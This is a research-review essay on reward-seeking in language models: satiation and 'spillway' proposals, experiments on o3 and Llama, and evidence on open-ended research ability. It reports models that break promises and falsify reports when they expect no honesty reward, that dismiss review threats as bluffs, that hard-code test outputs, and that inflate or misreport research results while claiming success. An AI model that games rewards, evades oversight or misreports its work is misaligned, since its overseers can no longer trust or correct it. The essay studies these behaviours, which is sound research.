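Changing the model's beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs, so the large change came from believing that a grader rewards honesty. A second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

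These results don't measure skill. A model that keeps its promise cannot finish the task, so counting only finished tasks could make the 9 per cent copy look as if it had forgotten how to program. In the tests of coding style, the researchers discarded attempts with garbled output or no valid solution, which are the attempts most likely to reveal a loss of skill. Both copies also believed that a grader existed. The experiment therefore shows how much the grader's wishes affect what the model does, but not how well the model works when it thinks nobody is grading.

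The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways, though those changes would produce a gap only if they differed between the two copies.

### Behaviour with no grader in view

Højmark and colleagues warn about situations without grading because, they argue, a reward-seeking model would then have no approval to guide its behaviour. A model may also seek approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights, and it would have no reason to continue once graders could no longer affect that purpose. The o3 experiments did not test this argument.

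Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is unclear how a model that wants only reward would behave if it believed no reward was available. The post gives two reasons such a model might carry on as before. Developers may continue to train it on real work, or it may act as though it is in training because it cannot rule that out.

A model's effort could depend heavily on whether it suspects a grader is present. Suppose careful work raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.9 when graded, and the model also has a mild preference for finishing quickly, worth 0.05 on the same scale. If it thinks a grader is present with probability p, careful work is worth an extra 0.4p, so it works carefully as long as p is above 0.125. Its effort could stay constant while p fell a long way, then drop suddenly at that threshold. Without the preference for finishing quickly, it would work carefully at any p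 above zero.

The late o3 checkpoint was quick to look for a grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the model is told to give one kind of number, but a stray field in the prompt hints that another kind will be rewarded. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released version of o3. It ignored the hint when the field was named something like "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying whatever stood out. It even followed a hint written in a deliberately unreadable programming language, which it decoded by reasoning alone.

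The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when told that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some of these cases, it had decided that the threat was a bluff. A model that can dismiss a warning about review might also dismiss an assurance that nobody is grading, so an experimenter who gives such an assurance has to check that the model believes it.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, to weaken its internal representation of its grader, and the model's training reward fell. This suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward. But the reward could have fallen because the model did worse work or because it exploited fewer flaws in the grading, and only worse work would be a loss of useful performance.

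### What satiation might do to skill

A model told that nobody is grading its work can still suspect that someone is. Satiation, which gives the model full marks whatever it does, is meant to make that suspicion irrelevant, because careful work then adds nothing to the score even if the model is certain it is being graded.

Redwood Research's proposal for a "spillway" motivation, named after the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam, would prepare a model for this promise. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would give the model an openly acknowledged wish to score well on the current task. If a faulty grader later rewarded cheating, training would strengthen this wish instead of something more dangerous, such as a desire for power. Once the model was deployed, its developers would guarantee it full marks, so its other motives, ideally including a wish to help, would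 guide its work.

According to the proposal, satiating the model could make it less useful in two ways. The model might associate the abilities it gained in reinforcement learning with seeking a score, and be unable to use them for anything else once satiated. Or it might keep the abilities but stop thinking hard and retrying when it fails. Developers could offer extra score for good work, but that could bring back the cheating.

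In its more general case for satiation, Redwood Research gives the example of a model whose program has just failed its tests for the tenth time. The prospect of reward may have kept the model going, and without it, a competing drive to be efficient may make the model stop. Training may also have balanced several drives against one another, so that removing one upsets the rest. Even if its motivation doesn't change, the model may do worse because it has never worked with reward promised whether or not it succeeds. Some people who commented on the draft could not see why usefulness would fall at all, while others were nearly certain that it would.

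Whether a model slackens when most of its score is guaranteed depends on what else it wants. If developers guarantee 99 per cent of the score and let the quality of the work decide the rest, careful work adds only 0.004 in the earlier calculation. That is less than the 0.05 the model gains by finishing quickly, so it cuts corners. A model that cared only about score would still work just as hard for the 0.004. Redwood Research concludes that satiation may reduce usefulness most in the models that least needed it for safety, because a model that slackens is not pursuing reward single-mindedly.

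Satiation, or guaranteeing a model a high score, could also improve its work. Redwood Research compares a reward-seeking model to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls the food but is easily distracted by a spilled bag of it. On a task that nobody can check properly, such a model can score highly with work that only looks good. If it also has some motivation to help, a guaranteed score might let that motivation guide its work instead.

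If a satiated model gets worse, Redwood Research expects that a little further training could restore its performance, since the abilities would still be in its weights. Developers who want to keep their promise could guarantee a score of at least 0.99 and train on the remaining 0.01. With GRPO, this would work as well as training on the full range, because the algorithm removes the scale of the rewards. But the training might teach the model to care a lot about the last 0.01, and then the guarantee would no longer satisfy it.

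### A first test on Llama 3.3 70B

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a preliminary experiment by the group behind the spillway proposal. The researchers used GRPO to train Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on 93 programming problems. In each problem, one test expected an answer that was off by one, so a correct program could not earn the reward. The prompt showed the tests, and the model could pass them by writing the expected outputs directly into its program.

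Before reinforcement learning, the model first read invented documents about an AI called PRISM-4, which likes a high score but stops caring once it is sure of one. It then learned from 200 examples in which PRISM-4 has no guaranteed score, reasons about wanting a high one, and decides to cheat. Throughout reinforcement learning, the model was told in its instructions that it was PRISM-4 and that its score was not guaranteed. In the test, which used ten other problems, it was told that it would score 1 whatever it did.

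The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which developers ask the model to cheat during training so that it associates cheating with the request. The table shows how often each model cheated in the test.

| Method | Cheating in the test |
|---|---|
| Documents and examples, then a guaranteed score | about 10% |
| Documents without the examples, then a guaranteed score | about 100% |
| A general request to cheat, in training only | about 50% |
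| A request for this particular cheat, in training only | about 0% |

The inoculated models had no preparatory training, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven. However, the model with full preparation had learned to cheat almost every time in training, and it cheated much less when promised full marks.

The change of prompt, rather than satiation, may have caused that fall. A reader commented that the model may have learned to cheat when given one instruction and not carried the habit over to a different one. To test this, the researchers could train with one irrelevant sentence in the instructions and test with another. Another reader suggested changing only a few words between training and test. The inoculation results make the objection more plausible, because those models also cheated less under a different prompt without having been promised anything.

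In the run without examples, the model kept cheating when told that its score was guaranteed, so changing the prompt is not always enough to stop cheating. But the examples may simply have taught the prepared model to connect cheating with the statement that its score was not guaranteed. They had also raised its rate of cheating under that statement to about 40 per cent before reinforcement learning began, while its rate under the guarantee was about zero. The model then had less cheating left to learn during reinforcement learning, so less could spread to the test prompt. Across the experiment's 95 runs, models that learned more cheating in training tended to cheat more in the test, though the researchers found six clear exceptions.

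The prepared model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests when its score was not guaranteed. An honest program would have earned full marks on these problems, so a desire for a high score does not explain the cheating. The researchers acknowledge that the model had not acquired the motivation they intended, and blame the examples, which only showed PRISM-4 cheating.

The post does not report how many correct programs the model wrote, so it is unknown whether satiation changed that number. The 90 per cent of attempts without cheating could have been good solutions, poor ones or a mixture. There was no reason to expect the training to improve the model's programming, since every problem penalised correct answers, and the researchers say that leaving the model untrained would have been better. They list the effect on usefulness as an open question. An easy first test would be to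 run the satiated model's programs against corrected tests and compare the results with those of the original Llama.

### Effort when the stakes change

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured how hard models with no special training work under different incentives. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted 94 per cent of its other choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of language models compared pairs of entries without seeing what was at stake.

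| Prompt A | Prompt B | A judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Appeal to try hard | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first two results are indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. A plain appeal to try hard did improve the models' work, so they had not already been doing their best. Letting them reason first made no difference on essays.

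This is good evidence that a model's stated preferences need not affect its effort. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking, because the outcomes were events in the world rather than scores. Every prompt also described a competition, so the models always had reason to expect a judge. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, which may have been trained with much more reinforcement learning.

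Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested promises, threats and discouragement on five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They put a sentence of this kind before each of more than 1,300 small tasks, and another language model rated the answers for quality and apparent effort. Calling the task meaningless, or saying that effort would make no difference, lowered both ratings and shortened the answers. Promising a $1,000 reward had mixed effects. Threatening a loss of money worked better than the promise in four of the five models and reliably produced longer answers.

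The model may have tried less because it was following an instruction. One of the discouraging sentences said that there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction not to try, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models respond strongly to direct instructions about effort. A model that works for a reward would also be expected to try less, but following an instruction is a simpler explanation.

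Telling a model that it is being graded seems to have little effect on some kinds of behaviour. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models for behaviour such as lying. Sentences such as "you are graded on accuracy" made no difference in four tasks, but incentives did in a bargaining task and a committee task, where they were part of the rules. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) found a modest effect on accuracy in the small model gpt-oss-20b. Praise for caution made the model slightly more accurate when it reasoned at length and reduced its confident mistakes, while praise for competence made its answers shorter and riskier.

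None of these studies measured how many answers a model gets right after being told that nobody will grade its work. The closest are Zhou and Ackerman's competition with nothing at stake, which still implied a judge, and Nahum and colleagues' meaningless tasks, whose wording also discouraged effort.

### Habits that outlast the reward, and effort that might not

Redwood Research concedes that satiation would fail against reflexive cheating. A model may have learned to end a program before the tests run whenever they look difficult. If it does this out of habit rather than to get a score, guaranteeing it a score would not change its behavior. Adams's heavily trained rats similarly kept pressing a lever after the food had lost its value.

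Useful skills can be reflexive in the same way. Turner's account, in which reward strengthens behaviour without becoming the agent's goal, suggests that much of what a model learns in training is reflexive. A model that has learned to write correct Python probably indents its code without considering how it will be graded. If belief in a grader supports any part of a model's performance, it is more likely to support persistence than basic skills. Running the tests again, checking a doubtful source or thinking for another thousand words takes extra work that the model can easily skip. A satiated model might then do as well as before on easy tasks and worse on long ones.

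The evidence for habits comes mainly from smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B searched the web on mathematics problems because of a label, and the Llama model trained without examples kept cheating after being promised full marks. The strongest evidence for score-directed behaviour comes from the late o3 checkpoint. The grader's influence on o3 grew during training, so models with much more reinforcement learning may respond to incentives even though Zhou and Ackerman's models did not. But o3's promises and coding style are choices between things it could already do, and the grader may affect its effort less than it affected those choices.

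An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving one frozen model a set of long programming tasks with accurate, hidden tests. Each task would come with one of four sentences, saying that the work will be graded, that nobody will grade it, that full marks are certain, or something irrelevant of the same length. If the irrelevant sentence lowers the number of correct programs as much as the others do, the model is reacting to an unfamiliar prompt. If only the statements about grading lower it, the experimenters could keep them and add a plain request to try hard. A full recovery would mean that the model had kept its skill and reduced its effort. If the model tried hard and still failed, the skill itself would seem to depend on expecting a score.

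## Frontier models on tasks with no automatic check

A deployed model usually works without a verifier, whether it is repairing a program or planning a study. During training, a test suite can check millions of program repairs without anyone reading them, but a study can succeed in several ways, and its value may become clear only years later. For tasks like this, developers can use reward models based on human judgements or language models that grade work against a list of criteria, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Both give proxy rewards, which are easier to exploit when they rest on less independent evidence.

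If RLVR teaches general skills, those skills should also help with work that no verifier can score. Much of the evidence concerns AI research, which the leading companies hope to automate.

### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a technique as good as one that people had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours without internet access and asked it to develop a new training method that would beat a strong baseline.

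Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved, on a generous reading, 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement but made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that kept to the task achieved 15 per cent, apparently by copying techniques from Sol's existing knowledge. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups implied success. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, and with enough repeats a useless method can look good by luck. If a run's score varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

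The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the paper's results, and Fable 5 didn't either when the researchers gave it the text, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

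This task did have an automatic check, since the agents could measure whether a method beat the baseline. The result is therefore evidence that invention is difficult for these models even when they can measure success. But it compares them with a human project known to have succeeded, and many researchers with 3,000 hours of computing would probably not have found anything as good as SDPO either.

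### Research graded by the people who did it first

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors of those papers to grade the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, graphics processors and open internet access.

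| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software around the model. They also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

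The agents' difficulty was in choosing what to do. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours. It still had 110 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach and finally argued that no such detector could exist.

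Language models that reviewed the drafts raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents may have been better at recognising weak research than at improving it. But both papers were weak, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

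Some of the failures did not involve scientific judgement. Both papers exceeded a nine-page limit that a program could have checked. Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent, so they may have been able to do somewhat better. Agents with these faults would also do badly on long tasks that have a verifier.

The researchers repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. Sol found a real data set but made no new contribution, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They did not test Fable 5, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's experiment.

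Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The project's leaders also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But the reviewers named specific flaws, such as conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and bias alone is unlikely to explain these criticisms.

Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate that work.

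### Judging which research is worth doing

Researchers have to choose projects before knowing how they will turn out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE* to measure whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each of the benchmark's 92 pairs contains two proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with these rankings 77 per cent of the time.

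Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, and the other 18 models were near chance. Luck could explain much of Fable 5's lead, because the best of 19 models guessing at random would be expected to score about 60 per cent. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, and from 46 to 58 per cent when it had to score each proposal separately, which makes pure luck less likely. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models again scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

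Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score therefore implies only about 4 correct choices in the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would have got about 9 right, so Fable 5 seems to have applied a consistent but wrong standard to these pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. The low score therefore came at least partly from applying skill to the wrong criterion, which a change of prompt could partly correct.

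The human labels are also noisy. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Suppose that each proposal pair has a right answer, and that a label and a second researcher are each right with probability q and make independent mistakes. They will then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. By the same reasoning, a model that matches 60 per cent of the labels is right about 64 per cent of the time. Random mistakes in the labels therefore make the gap between researchers and Fable 5 look smaller than it is. Mistakes that researchers share would have a different effect, since a model could be right when it disagrees with a fashionable opinion. Nobody has tested this by carrying out the proposals.

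When *TASTE* was announced on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal and then four minutes to discuss it.

Models do much better when each decision produces a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, ran them. They compared the models with the best of at least two human experts on each problem. A model that reaches the same score as the expert in half the computing time has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

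Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. Their result and the *TASTE* scores fit the idea that models have good judgement only where a check exists. But the two tests used different models and measured different skills. *TasteVal* also gave the models results to learn from during the test, which would help an agent regardless of the rewards it received in training.

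*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read research published up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then judged them against human papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts rated the work without knowing which came from an AI, and the proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models had probably not found good directions that people had missed. However, ratings of expected success are opinions, and reviewers may underrate unfamiliar ideas.

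### Code that passes tests and code that people would accept

Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same code can be both tested automatically and reviewed by a person. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, made this comparison in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

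In a larger comparison METR published in 2026, maintainers of three projects reviewed code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming tasks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they also rejected human solutions.

These comparisons hold the task and the code fixed, so a harder task cannot explain the difference. The agents may have neglected quality because tests had never rewarded them for it, or because they did not know what the maintainers wanted. They also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. All of the agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

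Newer models have drawn similar complaints. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often cannot work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression, but we would expect this behavior if training had rewarded high ratings from the grader more reliably than it rewarded doing what the user wanted.

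### Successes outside mathematics and programming

General-purpose models have also done well in fields that seem far from the usual training tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 models could use reasoning and code to design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the language model was not solely responsible for the result.

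In the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

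These cases count against the view that RLVR makes models good only at mathematics and programming, but all three tasks have an objective check. A laboratory can measure binding, a simulator records whether the robot succeeded, and a forecast can eventually be compared with what happened. Developers could therefore have trained models on similar tasks. Questions about past events would be especially easy to use, if the model did not already know the answers. Without knowing the training data, outsiders cannot tell whether a model succeeded because a skill transferred or because it had trained on something similar.

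The same contrast exists within safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks can measure all ten, but no benchmark can score the *TASTE* proposals, which come from the same field.

Successes that people can check are also more likely to become well known, because they are more convincing. It would be much harder to show that a model was excellent at judging research proposals than to show that a model had designed a binding protein.

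### The "growing chasm" and a reply

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. All three also worked on the study in which the agents' papers were rejected.

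There is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. The evidence for growth is that newer models have not clearly improved on *TASTE*, while the best models' computing multiplier on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the models' final scores on *TasteVal*, which ignore how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Whether progress on checkable tasks seems to be speeding up therefore depends on the measure. In forecasting, where answers arrive only after weeks or months, the gap between people and machines has nearly closed.

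Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is a strong reply to this concern. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If weak judgement on open-ended questions were a serious limit, one might expect its effects to have shown up by now.

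The reply is a stronger objection to predictions of slow progress than to the gap. People at Anthropic can choose research directions while agents do most of the engineering, so research could accelerate even if the agents' judgement stayed poor. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI development may not depend on the open-ended skills they tested. The estimate of doubled progress also relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores and so mainly reflects tasks with checkable answers. The disagreement would grow if companies let agents choose research directions without people, because progress would then depend on the skills that *TASTE* and the rejected papers give reason to doubt.

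### Other explanations for the gap

Open-ended tasks are often longer and harder than checkable ones, so agents might do worse on them even if training rewards made no difference. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. A program checks every step, yet the best model, Opus 5.5, completed the whole project in only 18.5 per cent of its attempts, and 38 projects were not completed by any model. An agent that passed each step 81 per cent of the time would complete an eight-step project at about that rate, since 0.81⁸ is 0.185. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success, much like the agents in Epoch AI's test. A research project also has many steps, so an agent can fail at it without being especially bad at any kind of work.

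Frontier models may also have been trained on open-ended work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes Faraday, a research agent trained with a modified form of GRPO. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grading criteria for each task, and another model used them to assign the reward. Faraday beat both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent of machine-learning tasks like those in its training, and on 60 per cent of scientific tasks unlike them. Developers can evidently train models for work that has no exact answer. But the judge in these comparisons also relied on written criteria, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what such judges score highly. Outsiders do not know how much of this training other frontier models have received.

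The judges are another source of uncertainty. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Random disagreement makes good and bad work look more alike, and a shared preference for familiar approaches could make AI work look worse than it is. An easily impressed judge makes the work look better than it is. In the personas and tables projects, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers.

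Comparing models does not isolate the effect of training either. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with their scores on a benchmark in which they choose between two options partway through a long task. The correlation was positive, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.04 to 0.89. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on SWE-bench Verified and tenth on the choice benchmark, while GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified and second on the choice benchmark. Even without any transfer from RLVR, differences in model size or pretraining quality could produce a strong correlation.

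Some evidence comes from tests that vary how much a frozen model reasons. Of the five models that Baig and colleagues tested this way, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both versions of *TASTE*. In Kirgis and colleagues' pilot runs, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers and skimmed the literature when it ran without reasoning, but it made the same basic mistakes as it did with reasoning. Longer reasoning can therefore help with some open-ended work. These tests do not show whether RLVR taught the model to reason in a way that helps, because they compare the same weights with different amounts of reasoning.

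A direct test would train copies of one pretrained model with and without RLVR on mathematics and programming, then have experts compare their answers to open-ended questions without knowing which copy wrote them. To avoid relying on unreliable judges, researchers could instead use tasks with an objective check, such as protein binding or forecasting, and keep anything similar out of the training. The model would get no reward for these tasks, but researchers could still score its work exactly. They could also match the tasks for difficulty by measuring how well a model does after training on them directly. Xi and colleagues' experiments with shopping, search and household environments were a small version of this design, and little of what their models learned carried over.
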